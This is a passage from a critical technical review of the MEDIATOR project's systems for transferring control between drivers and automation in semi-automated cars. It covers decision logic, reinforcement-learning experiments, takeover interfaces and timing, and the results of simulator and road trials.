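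Vermunt then repeated the base case with uncertain transfers of control. Each attempt to raise or lower the level succeeded with a probability of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and a transfer could take at most one, three or five attempts. Varying these values separately for raising and lowering gave 81 settings.

| Result for the planner | Settings |
|---|---|
| Completed the trip | 18 |
| Emergency stop at step 14 | 9 |
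| Emergency stop at step 9 | 54 |

The rule-based program stopped at step 14 in all 81 settings, so the planner did better in 18 of them and stopped sooner in 54. The rule-based program probably got past step 9 because it did not require a guarantee that a transfer would finish in time.

The probability of success made no difference to which trips the planner completed. It failed when a transfer could take too many attempts, because it had to allow for the longest possible transfer. This is a serious weakness for a mediating system, since real drivers may need many seconds to take over. In the trips it completed, the planner tended to use less automation when transfers could take longer, because it had to start lowering the automation level earlier.

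A simpler scenario shows how cautious this makes the planner. The driver is fit throughout and the automation is available for ten steps, so the only reason to raise the automation level is comfort. When returning to manual driving was uncertain enough, the planner never raised the level.

### Planning for the worst case

Fitness measurements have errors, so the car's true state lies in a range around the estimate. Vermunt's planner uses the worst point in that range. If driver fitness is probably 2 but could be 1, the planner treats it as 1.

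The usual alternative is a partially observable Markov decision process, which assigns a probability to each state the car might be in and uses those probabilities to weigh the possible results of an action. Vermunt rejected it for safety decisions because it could allow a small risk of disaster in return for a large gain. That is a good reason not to trade safety for comfort, but an emergency stop on a motorway is dangerous too. A planner that stops the car whenever the worst case looks unsafe may therefore replace a small risk with a larger one.

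Suppose the driver and the automation both have an estimated fitness of 2, with a 2% chance for each that the true value is 1. In the worst case both values are 1, so no automation level is safe and the car has to stop. But level 1 needs only a driver fitness of 2 and an automation fitness of 1, so there is a 98% chance that it is safe. A planner that weighed probabilities would compare the 2% chance that level 1 is unsafe with the danger of stopping.

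Fatigue detectors are unreliable, so a planner that allowed for their errors could rarely count on a fit driver and would often forecast a bad worst case. Vermunt concedes that a real system might constantly order emergency stops and that designers will have to accept some level of risk. The simulations could not show how often a real system would stop needlessly, because in them the forecast worst case always came true.

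### Putting two kinds of fitness on one scale

To decide who is fitter, a system needs a scale that applies to both a person and a machine. Vermunt's model scores the driver and the automation from 0 to 3, but on different scales. Its safety rule adds the two scores only as shorthand for two separate checks. A driver fitness of 2 means that the driver can do the driver's part at level 1, while an automation fitness of 2 means that the automation can do its part at level 2, so equal scores do not mean that they drive equally well.

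Each fitness score starts as a number between 0 and 1, which the program converts to a level using thresholds chosen by hand. A value of 0.65 becomes level 2 for the driver but level 1 for the automation. In the base case, the driver's value is 1 minus half the sleepiness value and half the distraction value. A driver who is completely distracted but not sleepy therefore gets about 0.5, which is enough for level 2.

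Vermunt needed some conversion to test the planner and did not present these numbers as measurements, but the safety guarantee still depends on them. The planner keeps the car out of every state classified as unsafe by the thresholds, so if a threshold is too low, the planner will treat a dangerous state as safe.

MEDIATOR's times to fitness and unfitness do have a true common unit, the second. They work well for planning a takeover, which is possible if

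time to driver fitness + duration of the transfer ≤ time to automation unfitness

If the driver needs 40 seconds to put away a laptop and take in the traffic, the transfer takes 10 seconds, and the automation can drive for another 90 seconds, there are 40 seconds to spare. But these times don't measure who drives better now, so a driver who will stay fit for two hours does not necessarily drive better than automation that will reach its exit in ten minutes.

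Estimating the probability of a crash over the next stretch of road for each option would allow a direct comparison between the driver, the automation and an emergency stop. Van Wyk, Khojandi and Masoud built a similar switching model. Ugurlu's *Reinforcement Learning for Switching of Semiautomated Vehicles Under Uncomfortable Driving Situations* describes it as reducing a trip's expected safety cost. These probabilities are hard to obtain because nobody yet knows how well either fitness estimate predicts crashes. Until that is known, the fit-enough rule is easier to defend because engineers can test each threshold separately.

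### Learning what to do by trial and error

TU Delft's team contributed reinforcement-learning algorithms for MEDIATOR's decisions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulation and learns from rewards and penalties which actions work best. Three bachelor's students at the university applied the method to different parts of the problem and compared it with handwritten decision trees, which are sets of if-then rules. All three used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action.

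In *Optimizing driving entity switching of semi-automated vehicles under automation degradation*, Bakos studied what to do when the automation becomes unfit. The simulated car could be driven manually or drive itself at SAE level 4. In half of the trips, the automation failed without warning and stayed unavailable. The program could suggest a switch, enforce one or make an emergency stop. Drivers accepted 80% of suggestions, rejected 10% and ignored the rest. The simulation assigned an invented 10% chance of an accident to each step in which an unfit driver or unfit automation was in control, which put both on the same scale of risk.

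| | Decision tree | First learned policy | Second learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips with an accident | 1.3% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Trips completed | 17.6% | 6.4% | 0.08% |
| Enforced switches to manual that the driver had approved | 100% | 22% | 58% |
| Emergency stops that were correct | 100% | 81% | 57% |

The second learned policy had few accidents, but it completed only 4 of its 5,000 trips and presumably ended most of the others with an emergency stop. Many stops were unavoidable in this simulation, because drivers became unfit after steering for 30 to 50 steps and the automation might have failed permanently. Still, over 40% of that policy's stops were incorrect. Bakos tried more than 200 training runs with different rewards. The decision tree also collected more reward than the learned policies, so they did not maximize even the reward they were trained on.

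Learning worked better on a narrower problem. In Latoškinas's *Reinforcement Learning approach for decision-making in driver control shifting for semi-autonomous driving*, the driver asks for a particular automation level, and the program can grant the request, reject it, suggest another level or prepare the driver. The simulation works out the safe level closest to the request, and the program can move the car only to that level. Across a million simulated requests, the learned policy took 4.5 seconds on average to respond and the decision tree 5.0. Neither made an unsafe change, because the simulation did not allow one. The learned policy failed to satisfy two requests, and its slowest response took 63 seconds, compared with 40 for the decision tree.

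Small changes in the rewards produced odd behaviour. When Latoškinas removed the penalty for doing nothing while a request was pending, the program learned to wait, and about 1% of its actions were missed chances to grant the request. With the penalty, such misses almost disappeared.

Ugurlu's program responds to discomfort. It suggests automation in traffic jams, in poor visibility or on long trips, and manual driving when the driver is in a hurry. The deep Q-network ended the discomfort in 1.1 steps on average, about half the time the decision tree took. But under both policies, about a third of the actions switched control to a driver or automation that was not yet fit. Another learning algorithm reduced that share to 22%, mainly because it rarely switched.

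Latoškinas built the safety limits into the simulation, so the program had to learn only how to be quick and comfortable. Ugurlu set no such limits, and both the learned and the hand-written policies made unsafe switches. This suggests that in a real car, a fit-enough rule could set the limits and a learned policy could choose among the remaining actions. Bakos and Latoškinas both expect learned policies to handle noisy measurements better than decision trees do. That would be a strong argument for learned policies, but neither tested it.

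Vermunt adds that a system that takes control away from a person should be able to explain why, and its designers should be able to predict what it will do. This requirement favours simple methods such as decision trees, which engineers can read line by line, unlike neural networks. A planner falls between the two because engineers can inspect its rules, but its decisions are only as explainable as the fitness estimates it receives.

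### Shifting steering authority by degrees

All of these programs choose between a few fixed levels, so a small error in a fitness estimate can change who steers. Decision logic can instead gradually increase the driver's share of the steering as their fitness returns.

*Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of this kind built for takeovers. The system uses a camera to rate the driver's attention as low or high, and uses the steering system to estimate, from the stiffness of the driver's arms, whether the driver is ready to steer. It combines the two into a rating of the driver's ability as low, medium or high, which caps the driver's share of the steering at 30%, 60% or 90% respectively. The cap rises to 100% once a high-ability driver reaches a 90% share.

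The driver's share *α* is the turning force the driver applies to the wheel, *T*ₕ, divided by the force needed to keep the car on course, *T*ᵣ, up to the cap *c*:

*α* = min(*c*, *T*ₕ / *T*ᵣ)

A driver who supplies half of the force needed has a share of 50%, or 30% if they are still looking at a phone. While the share is below 60%, the wheel guides the driver's hands in the right direction, and above that it only makes small corrections. The takeover is complete when the share has stayed at 90% or more for 1.5 seconds.

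Throughout the takeover, the automation adds whatever steering force the driver doesn't supply, so the total equals what it has calculated as correct. The driver practises steering while the automation keeps the car on course. This suits a planned takeover, such as one before a motorway exit. If the automation has misread the road, however, it would guide the driver towards the wrong path.

Twenty-six people tried the system on a test track at 36 km/h, after reading the news on a phone while the car drove itself. Lv and colleagues compared it with a simpler method in which the automation's steering force fades out at a fixed rate. The time from the takeover request to stable steering was 4.4 seconds with the system in both a curve and a lane change, compared with 8.0 and 7.9 seconds with the simpler method. The steering also varied less between drivers with the system.

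The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because "stable" refers to the driver's share of the force, which the guidance is designed to raise. The method also needs a road that requires steering, because on a straight road the force needed is close to zero and the share is hard to calculate. The tests included no emergencies.

Authority can also depend on the situation instead of the driver's state. *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* (Marcano, Tango and colleagues, 2022) describes a car with level 2 automation that is stuck behind a truck on a two-way road and cannot see whether the other lane is free. The driver may pull out, and the system can resist with a steering force that ranges smoothly from none to more than the driver can exert. It sets the force using fuzzy logic, in which a value can partly belong to more than one category, so an oncoming car might be mostly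 "close" and slightly "far". Rules combine that distance with the lane position and direction of movement of the driver's car.

Thirteen people drove the shared system in a simulator, where they were told to overtake as fast as they could without an accident. They also drove a standard level 2 system that switched off when they steered firmly. About 97% of overtaking attempts were safe with the shared system, about 20 percentage points more than with the standard one, and near misses fell from seven to one. Each system had one crash. Much of the benefit probably came from having any steering correction at all, since the standard system gave no help once the driver had pulled out.

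This design never estimates the driver's fitness, so it avoids the errors of driver monitoring and can stop an alert driver from making a bad decision. But it reacts only once the car is moving into danger, so it could not wake a drowsy driver five minutes before a motorway exit, which is the kind of problem a mediating system is meant to solve.

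## Carrying out a transfer of control

Once the decision logic selects a transfer of control, the interface must carry it out with a person who may be texting, watching a film or asleep. That person needs to know who is in control and, if it is the automation, for how long. Van Nes and colleagues based MEDIATOR's three driving modes on these two questions because drivers find the SAE levels hard to understand.

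| | Continuous Mediation | Driver in Stand-By | Time to Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable SAE level | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| In control | Driver, with support such as lane keeping | Automation | Automation |
| Driver's responsibility | All of the driving, all of the time | Staying able to resume control within a few seconds | None until the system calls the driver back |
| What the driver may do | Drive or monitor, nothing else | Short tasks, such as sending a text or eating a snack | Work, watch a film or sleep, possibly for hours |

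These are the driver's duties under the design, which may differ from the legal ones. A driver leaving Time to Sleep always passes through Stand-By before entering Continuous Mediation, so the system never gives control directly to someone who is asleep. The system also keeps the driver in Stand-By whenever uncertainty about the automation is too high to allow sleep.

### The time budget

The time budget is how long the automation is expected to drive before the driver must resume control, based on the forecast of time to automation unfitness. A driver might use three minutes to answer a message or two hours to watch a film. SWOV counts showing the time budget continuously as a preventive action in itself.

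In MEDIATOR's final design, the driver's display showed a strip of road with colours, icons and timers marking the current driving mode, the time left in it and how long the next mode would last. Manual driving had no timer because it was always available.

If the system allows 30 minutes for a driver's grogginess to wear off, a two-hour time budget leaves 90 minutes for sleep. At 100 km/h, the system would have to wake the driver 50 km before the motorway exit.

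### A planned takeover, step by step

*HMI Functional Requirements* (van Grondelle, van Egmond and colleagues, 2021) sets out one sequence for every transfer, called a ritual. Its final form has three signals separated by intervals, and the third signal coincides with the transfer. The order is fixed so that drivers can learn it quickly, but the signals vary in timing, strength and whether drivers see, hear or feel them.

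Suppose a driver is asleep on a motorway and the automation cannot drive beyond the next exit. The takeover would then go as follows:

1. **Forecast.** The system predicts when the car will reach the exit, and the display shows the remaining time and the reason for the change.
2. **Return to Stand-By.** The system wakes the driver well before the exit, while the automation keeps driving.
3. **Check of the driver.** The system monitors the driver's fitness during both intervals. If the driver is not fit, the next signal comes sooner and may be stronger.
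4. **Notice.** In one of the project's test cars, the signals came 30, 10 and 3 seconds before the automation stopped driving. At 100 km/h, that is 833, 278 and 83 metres before the limit. Lights on the steering wheel go out one by one as a countdown.
5. **Confirmation.** The driver takes hold of the controls and accepts the new mode.
6. **Transfer.** The car enters Continuous Mediation, the interface confirms the change, and the driver is responsible again.

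The designers added the preparation between waking and taking over after a small test in a mock-up car. Six people did other tasks for two and a half minutes, until light strips beside the windscreen called them back. The lights got their attention, but some returned to their tasks before the takeover request. Most then took over without checking the traffic first, possibly because the mock-up's mirrors showed nothing. Some also wanted a clear confirmation that they were now in control. In response, the designers added seat vibration and step-by-step messages to keep drivers attentive until the transfer.

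An unplanned takeover leaves no time for most of these steps. The lights on the wheel pulse red instead of counting down, and the seat belt pulls against the driver's body. These warnings can work for a driver in Stand-By. A sleeping driver could not respond in time, so Time to Sleep is safe only if the automation can stop the car without help.

### How long drivers take

Whether 30 seconds is enough depends on how quickly people can resume driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles from 2010 to 2025 on this question. It defines takeover time as the time from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually identify that input by the steering wheel turning more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moving more than 10% of its range.

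They use "time budget" more narrowly than MEDIATOR does, to mean the seconds between the takeover request and the automation's limit. Below, "notice" means this shorter interval. Takeover performance is how well the person drives after taking over, measured for example by how close the car comes to a collision. Liang and her co-authors prefer the broader term "takeover outcomes", which also covers the driver's workload and comfort.

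Liang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which studies' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the mean was 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that real cars and simulators give different results. Another likely reason for the difference is that the manufacturers' drivers were testing the cars and already watching the road.

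Several experiments in the review show what lengthens takeover time. Each row of the table compares average times under different conditions within one experiment.

| What differed | Shorter takeover time | Longer takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | 2.58 s in light traffic | 3.52 s in dense traffic |
| Phone conversation | 2.58 s without | 2.76 s with |
| Age, for drivers who were reading | 3.61 s for younger drivers | 4.33 s for older drivers |
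| Type of warning, for drivers watching a video | 1.88 s with visual signal and vibration | 2.42 s with visual signal only |
| Notice given | 2.07 s with 3 s of notice | 3.47 s with 11 s of notice |

Not every study found an effect of age. The experiment on traffic density found no significant difference between younger and older drivers. The review lists 23 factors, many of which occur together, so their effects are hard to separate.

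Averages are a poor basis for deciding how much notice to give, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. The times for older drivers who were reading had a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds, so someone two standard deviations slower than their average would need 8 seconds, which is more than the 7 seconds of notice that experiments commonly give.

### Why a fast response can be a poor one

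Drivers given less notice usually respond sooner, but mainly because they have to. In the experiment on notice, drivers responded fastest with 3 seconds, but the researchers recommended 15 seconds. Very short notice tends to make people overreact, for example by braking or steering too hard.

Drivers put their hands back on the wheel largely by reflex, which takes about as long in simple situations as in difficult ones. Understanding the traffic takes longer, so a driver can be holding the wheel within two seconds and still not know about the car in the next lane. A good score on one safety measure also doesn't necessarily mean the driver took over well. A driver who brakes sharply may stay far from the car ahead, but the braking is uncomfortable and could surprise the driver behind.

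Liang and her co-authors therefore propose setting the notice as a sum:

notice = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to steady the car and complete the manoeuvre, and it allows for errors in the prediction. The reviewers used ten studies that recommended an amount of notice to calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. This is only a rough guide, because the studies tested different situations and judged success differently. One of them found 10 seconds acceptable, while another study found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

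According to the review, more notice improves safety only up to a point, and drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. The review shows this as an upside-down U, with the best outcomes in the middle, but does not fit the curve to data.

MEDIATOR's three signals can avoid the problem because the first can come early without requiring immediate action. By these figures, 30 seconds is ample for most drivers who are awake, and 10 seconds is about enough. The signal at 3 seconds leaves an average driver almost no spare time, so it can prompt someone who is already prepared but comes too late for someone who missed the first two.

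### A handover offered to a distracted driver

When control passes from the driver to the automation, the automation needs no time to start up or scan the surroundings. However, it is difficult for the driver to notice the offer to take over while looking at something else.

If a text message arrives while a driver is steering by hand on a clear motorway, the Mediator system can treat it as a comfort issue and suggest a handover before the driver reaches for the phone. If the driver is already reading the message, it becomes a safety issue. The 2021 requirements call for a coloured warning light after two seconds of distraction. If the driver does not react within five seconds, the light turns red and the system adds sound and vibration for another five seconds. The test car with the AttenD algorithm waited at least ten seconds longer before its second warning, and a car at 100 km/h travels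 278 metres in ten seconds.

Van Grondelle and colleagues also recommend placing the warning where the driver is looking, which could be on the phone. If enough automation is available, the warning comes with an offer to switch. Once the driver accepts, the car enters Stand-By, the distraction warnings stop, and the driver may finish reading.

The offer solves the problem only if the automation is fit for Stand-By. If the automation can only keep the lane and control speed, a handover leads to Continuous Mediation, where the driver still has to watch the road. A driver reading a message would then need to put the phone down whether or not they accepted the offer.

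A distracted driver might also see that automation is available and assume that it has already taken over. The project's later report, *Guidelines safe HMI design* (van Grondelle, van Egmond and colleagues, 2023), therefore recommends distinct signals for when automation is available, when it is being activated and when it is driving.

### When the driver does not respond or refuses

If the driver does not respond, the system escalates. In one of the test cars, the first warning for a tired driver combined a message, a sound, a gentle vibration in the seat belt and a seat cushion that inflated to make the driver sit up. The second had a louder sound, a voice message that the driver needed rest and another belt vibration. If the driver still did not respond, the system started an emergency transfer and the lights on the steering wheel pulsed red.

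Refusal is harder to deal with because the driver may have a good reason. In the 2021 report, participants played the driver, the automation and the mediator in a series of traffic scenes. In one scene, plants hid a cyclist from the automation until the last image, but the person playing the driver wanted to stop much earlier. Those playing the mediator mostly sided with the driver, though they found the decision difficult. Across the scenes, they tended to follow whichever side had been more cautious at the start. A refusal can therefore be evidence that the automation has missed something, and a system that treats it only as disobedience would ignore that evidence.

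The designers also expected people to reject a car that overruled them, since drivers are used to earning a licence once and then deciding for themselves. They planned a negotiation whose tone depends on the reason for the proposed change:

- For a change that would only improve comfort, the system tries to make the offer attractive, for example with parking benefits for drivers who regularly follow its advice.
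- For a change needed for safety, it persuades more firmly and may limit the car's speed or acceleration if the driver persists.

A special gear lever resists when the driver selects a mode the system advises against, and blocks modes that are unavailable. In early design work, rewards worked better than penalties, and explaining the reason for a proposal helped. However, the project's larger simulator and road studies did not test this negotiation between driver and system.

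The designers also left some cases unresolved. The 2021 report has the system force a handover when the driver is unfit and the automation is available, while the 2023 guidelines recommend persuasion even when the driver is unfit. Rewards and reduced speed seem unsuited to someone falling asleep at the wheel. If a driver refuses to take over at the end of the operational design domain, the automation cannot continue, so there is little to negotiate and the car has to stop.

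### Designing for mode awareness

A driver who misses a transfer can still avoid a mistake if the car makes its current mode obvious. The 2023 guidelines recommend using the whole interior to show the mode, so that drivers can tell it without reading a display. Amber light marks Assisted driving, which corresponds to Continuous Mediation, and purple marks Piloted driving, which covers both Stand-By and Time to Sleep. The designers chose amber because it is bright and keeps drivers alert, and purple because it attracts less attention. They ruled out red and green because they already have meanings in traffic.

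Van Grondelle and colleagues add several recommendations:

- Use the same sequence for every transfer, and adapt its timing to the situation and the driver.
- Show the current mode and the time left in it continuously, and give the reason for any coming change.
- Put the countdown in the driver's main line of sight, such as on the steering wheel.
- Use several senses at once for urgent requests.
- Tell drivers what to do, especially while they are new to the system.
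- Give each colour the same meaning in every make of car.

The evidence for the countdown on the wheel is modest. In a simulator experiment that the guidelines describe, 24 people tried an interface with 33 lights on the steering wheel, one with 20 lights on the windscreen and one with neither. Two-thirds ranked the steering-wheel lights first, but the differences in usability scores were not statistically significant.

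The evidence for coloured lighting comes largely from Tinga, van Zeumeren and colleagues (2023), in *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness*. They developed an interface with experts and focus groups, then tested it with 18 people in virtual reality. The participants saw manual driving and the three driving modes, thought aloud, filled in questionnaires and gave interviews. The researchers improved the design during the tests, a method called rapid iterative testing and evaluation.

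The result combined ambient light with a light bar on the steering wheel, a gear lever whose colour and position showed the mode, and a wide display with three sections. The section in front of the driver showed the time in the current mode and the time until the next one. The middle section showed the route in the colours of the current and coming modes, and the third was for entertainment.

Participants understood the interface well, found it usable and reported a fairly low task load. Some doubted that they would know what to do, because a coloured glow does not explain the driver's task. The study is useful for finding design problems but is weak evidence of safety, because the design changed between participants and the methods measured what people understood and felt, not how they drove. Tinga and colleagues called for tests in driving simulators and on roads.

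Information about the car may also work better than instructions. In another think-aloud test, 16 people better understood an interface that showed how reliable the automation was than one that showed what the driver should do. About 77% of their statements about the situation were correct, even though they had received little or no explanation beforehand. That is still not accurate enough for a driver who is about to fall asleep.

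This is a concern for the Piloted label, which covers both Stand-By and Time to Sleep. The designers merged the two to give drivers fewer modes to choose from, and the system switches between them by itself. But they differ in whether the driver may sleep. In the prototypes, the ambient light distinguished them only by a brighter or darker purple, so drivers had to rely on the icons and timers to be sure.

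### Does frequent switching cause the confusion it should prevent?

A mediating system may transfer control more often than a driver would choose to. This could reduce the risk from tired drivers and failing sensors but increase the risk from mode confusion.

A simple calculation shows when a switch is worthwhile. Let *r* be the harm avoided per minute by having the fitter party drive, and *d* the number of minutes before control switches back. Let *q* be the probability that the driver misunderstands a transfer, and *C* the harm this causes on average. Switching there and back takes two transfers, so it helps only if

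*rd* > 2*qC*, or *d* > 2*qC* / *r*

Suppose drivers misunderstand one transfer in 20, and each misunderstanding does as much harm as the fitter party would avoid in 100 minutes of driving. If control is later transferred back, with the same risk, the new arrangement would have to last more than ten minutes to prevent more harm than it causes. These numbers are invented, but they show that a short advantage can be a bad reason to switch even when both fitness estimates are correct.

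Having fewer modes should lower *q* because drivers have less to learn and remember. It helps less within Continuous Mediation. Van Nes and colleagues consider this mode especially prone to confusion because several functions may start or stop suddenly. If lane keeping stops at worn markings, for example, the driver has to steer, but the mode and the amber light stay the same.

Penalties for switching, like those in Vermunt's planner, directly reduce the number of transfers. Remaining in Stand-By has a similar effect when it is uncertain whether automation will stay available. The driver gives up the chance to sleep but avoids being woken repeatedly. Offers of automation also need limits, since some participants in the project's trials complained that the system suggested automation too often when messages arrived.

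Early notice has some experimental support. *Human machine interface design for continuous support of mode awareness* (Tinga, Cleij and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in an online simulation, advance information helped people understand coming changes without overloading them or making them rely on the automation too much. Early notice works only for changes the system can foresee, and the study compared kinds of information rather than rates of switching. To test the objection, researchers would have to vary how often control switches and check each time whether drivers know what they have to do.

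## What the trials of the Mediator system found

MEDIATOR's partners tested the Mediator system with more than 200 people and, according to CORDIS, collected 360 sets of data. Most participants liked the system. The evidence that it makes driving safer is much weaker, and hardly any of it concerns the central idea that control should go to whichever of the driver and the automation is fitter to drive. The partners who developed the system also ran the trials, which is a reason to give more weight to what participants did than to the opinions they gave.

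Two of the six prototypes, a computer simulation and a virtual-reality set-up, were for design work. The simulation had no human drivers, and CORDIS lists it as a study of how accurate the system's decisions were. The virtual-reality set-up was used to develop the interface, as in the test by Tinga and colleagues. The other four prototypes were two driving simulators and two cars.

Borowsky, Schwarz-Chassidim and colleagues describe three simulator studies in *Results of the MEDIATOR driving simulator evaluation studies*. Two, at Ben-Gurion University, covered level 2 driving, one dealing with fatigue and the other with distraction. Participants came back a week later for a second drive so the researchers could see whether any effects lasted. The third, at Chemnitz University of Technology, covered levels 2 and 3 and dealt mainly with comfort, for example in a traffic jam.

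### What was live and what was staged

Seventy-three people took part in the three road studies that Fiorentino and colleagues describe. The studies differed greatly in how much of the system was working.

| | Turin | Linköping | Volvo trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 50 | 7 professional test drivers |
| Route | 46 km | 82 km, driven twice | About an hour, driven ten times |
| Who drove | A professional | A professional | The participant, with level 2 automation |
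| Comparison | None | A simpler interface | The same car with some functions off |
| Distraction | Acted on request | Live, from an eye tracker | Live, from a camera |
| Fatigue | Imagined | Warnings triggered by the experimenter | Live, from a camera |
| Automation fitness | Scripted | Scripted | Live |

The Turin and Linköping studies used a Wizard of Oz set-up, in which a person plays the part of a machine. A professional driver drove a right-hand-drive Jeep Renegade. The participant sat on the left, behind a steering wheel and pedals that did nothing, and changed driving mode with a lever or, in one condition, a touchscreen. Participants knew the professional was driving, but the experimenters asked them to behave as if the car drove itself.

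This let ordinary people experience level 3 and 4 driving on public roads. The researchers could not measure how well anyone drove after a takeover, because the participants never drove.

The Volvo was the only car in which all the parts of the system ran together in real time, but it had only level 2 automation, so its drivers were responsible for the driving throughout. The seven drivers, six of them men, were used to prototypes. No road trial therefore combined ordinary drivers, automation that could drive without supervision and live estimates of both kinds of fitness, all of which the mediating approach needs in order to take control from an unfit driver.

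### Where the 40% figure comes from

CORDIS states that the Mediator system could reduce driver distraction by up to 40%. It does not name the study behind this figure, but the Linköping results give almost the same figure.

The relevant part of the Linköping drive was the first 5 km, about seven minutes through an urban area in Continuous Mediation. Participants were supposed to watch the road. A touchscreen beside the steering wheel showed grids of 25 arrows, and the experimenters encouraged participants to look for one pointing up as often as seemed reasonable in the traffic. The AttenD algorithm used data from an eye tracker and counted participants as distracted whenever its two-second buffer was empty.

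Each participant made the trip once with the Mediator interface and once with a simpler one, on different days and in balanced order. Eye-tracking data were usable for 27 of the 50 participants.

| Median | Simpler interface | Mediator interface | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time distracted | 1.12% | 0.67% | 0.02 |
| Longest distraction | 1.8 s | 1.0 s | 0.01 |

The relative reduction in the share of time distracted is

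(1.12 − 0.67) / 1.12 = 40%

The effect is small in absolute terms. Over seven minutes, the median time distracted was about 4.7 seconds with the simpler interface and 2.8 seconds with the Mediator interface, so the 40% reduction is a difference of about two seconds. Participants looked at the arrows for longer than these medians, because the algorithm does not count the time the buffer takes to empty.

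The result for the longest distraction may matter more. Fiorentino and colleagues cite earlier research in which a driver's longest glance away from the road predicted crash risk more consistently than total time looking away. If a single glance emptied the buffer, the medians correspond to glances of about 3.8 and 3.0 seconds. The system seems mainly to have shortened the longest distractions, since participants did not become distracted significantly less often and a typical distraction was not significantly shorter.

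The comparison favoured the Mediator system because the simpler interface gave no distraction warnings. With the Mediator interface, 24 of the 27 participants received at least one. A comparison with a car that had ordinary gaze warnings would have shown whether the rest of the Mediator system adds any benefit.

The Mediator interface also continuously displayed the driving mode and the time budget, and Fiorentino and her co-authors acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these features produced the effect. The result does not depend on full mediation, because the system could warn someone who had looked away for too long without comparing the driver with the automation or transferring control.

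The time budget could encourage distraction. One of the Volvo's drivers, a professional test driver, told the interviewers that it helped to know that assisted driving would last another nine minutes: "Then I can just quickly look at my notifications on my phone". But the Volvo's automation needed constant supervision. A countdown shows how long the automation should remain available, and drivers can easily mistake this for how long they can stop watching the road.

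The warnings also had faults. Some people in Linköping received them while checking the mirrors, the blind spot or traffic to the side. The warnings in the Volvo were too sensitive overall, yet one driver who tried to trigger them found that picking up a phone usually did so and closing the eyes did not.

### Sleepy drivers

Thirteen of the 50 Linköping participants came straight from a night shift to one of the most realistic tests in the project. All participants rated their sleepiness every five minutes on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, and a model also estimated it from their heartbeat. An experimenter in the back seat used both the ratings and the model's estimates to decide when to trigger a warning. The study therefore tested the effects of fatigue warnings given at about the right moment, but not whether a car can choose that moment.

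The warnings did not make people measurably less sleepy. Sleepiness ratings, heart rate and heart rate variability did not differ significantly before and after a warning. Sleepiness rose with distance in the same way under both interfaces, although the Mediator interface added an earlier warning, a vibrating seat belt and an inflating seat cushion to the simpler interface's icon and sound. Sixteen people nevertheless said in interviews that the belt was effective. It probably got their attention without making them less sleepy.

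The result for the wake-up message was slightly better. After about 20 minutes in Time to Sleep, the car returned to Stand-By and alerted the driver if they were sleepy. This happened in 16 of the 86 drives with usable data. Sleepiness ratings fell by an average of 0.57 points on the nine-point scale (0.26 among the night-shift workers and 0.68 among the others). Fiorentino and colleagues conclude that the message somewhat reduced tiredness caused by the drive, but not tiredness caused by lack of sleep.

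Even this may overstate the message's effect, because sleepiness had begun to fall before the message, as the car approached the city and traffic became denser. The two interfaces did equally well. After the message, participants' hearts also beat slightly more slowly and less evenly. The researchers present this as a similar result, but such changes usually suggest drowsiness or relaxation, so they are hard to read as signs that people were waking up.

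Preventing boredom worked better than correcting sleepiness. In the fatigue study at Ben-Gurion University, the system offered some drivers a trivia game while they supervised level 2 automation. Those who played stayed more aware of the situation than those who did not, even though physiological measurements and questionnaires showed no difference in fatigue. The game seems to have helped drivers keep paying attention without making them less tired.

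The groups in the trials may have been small. SAFER, a Swedish centre for traffic-safety research, describes a trivia experiment from the project that split 24 people at random between two conditions.

The result is surprising because a second task had the opposite effect on level 2 drivers in another of the project's simulator experiments. Connected Automated Driving reports that it also increased their mental workload. The kind of task probably matters, since a quiz that drivers can partly follow by ear may compete less with watching the road than a task that needs their eyes. Treating any pastime as a preventive action would be risky until someone compares several tasks directly.

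Both groups in the fatigue study also received hazard alerts. Borowsky and colleagues report that these drew drivers' attention to typical hazards and improved safety, whether or not the drivers played the game. This is one of the project's clearer safety results, but simulator software has the exact location of every hazard. A real car would fail to detect some hazards, and these would tend to be the ones its automation also misses.

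### Offers to hand over control

The Turin study covered three reasons for the system to offer a handover: drowsiness, distraction and an incoming text message. Participants imagined getting drowsy or receiving the message, and acted out distraction by not looking at the road. They rated nearly all parts of the interface positively in each case.

The participants' comments were more useful than the ratings. They thought drowsiness was the most dangerous of the situations and wanted the system to escalate faster when they were drowsy or distracted. When the offer of automation followed a text message, the display behind the steering wheel showed only that automation was available, so some participants could not tell why the offer had come.

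Having people imagine being drowsy cannot show whether a sleepy driver would accept the car's offer to take over the driving. None of the ten scenarios in Linköping tested this either, because the automation was already driving during the planned fatigue tests there.

The Linköping study tested offers to switch on people who were actually distracted. While they were "driving" manually, an unpleasant alarm sounded, and they could stop it only by finding and pressing a green button that kept moving around a screen. The Mediator system then suggested switching to Stand-By. The experimenter prompted participants who did not make a required switch, and the number of prompts is a rough measure of how well the system worked.

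| Change of mode | Reason | Prompts with simpler interface | Prompts with Mediator interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual to Stand-By | Driver distracted | 29 | 24 |
| Continuous Mediation to Stand-By | More automation available | 22 | 7 |
| Stand-By to Continuous Mediation | Planned takeover | 21 | 8 |
| Continuous Mediation to manual | Sudden failure | 40 | 32 |

The records cover 41 to 44 participants, depending on the event. When more automation became available on joining the motorway, most people switched without a prompt with the Mediator system, whereas half of them needed a prompt with the simpler interface.

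The Mediator system did much less well with distracted people, more than half of whom did not accept the offer of automation on their own. This contrasts with the questionnaires, in which participants strongly agreed that they would use automation more if the car offered it when they were distracted. Comparing the system with the simpler interface is of little use for distracted people, because that condition had no alarm and the experimenter simply asked participants to switch.

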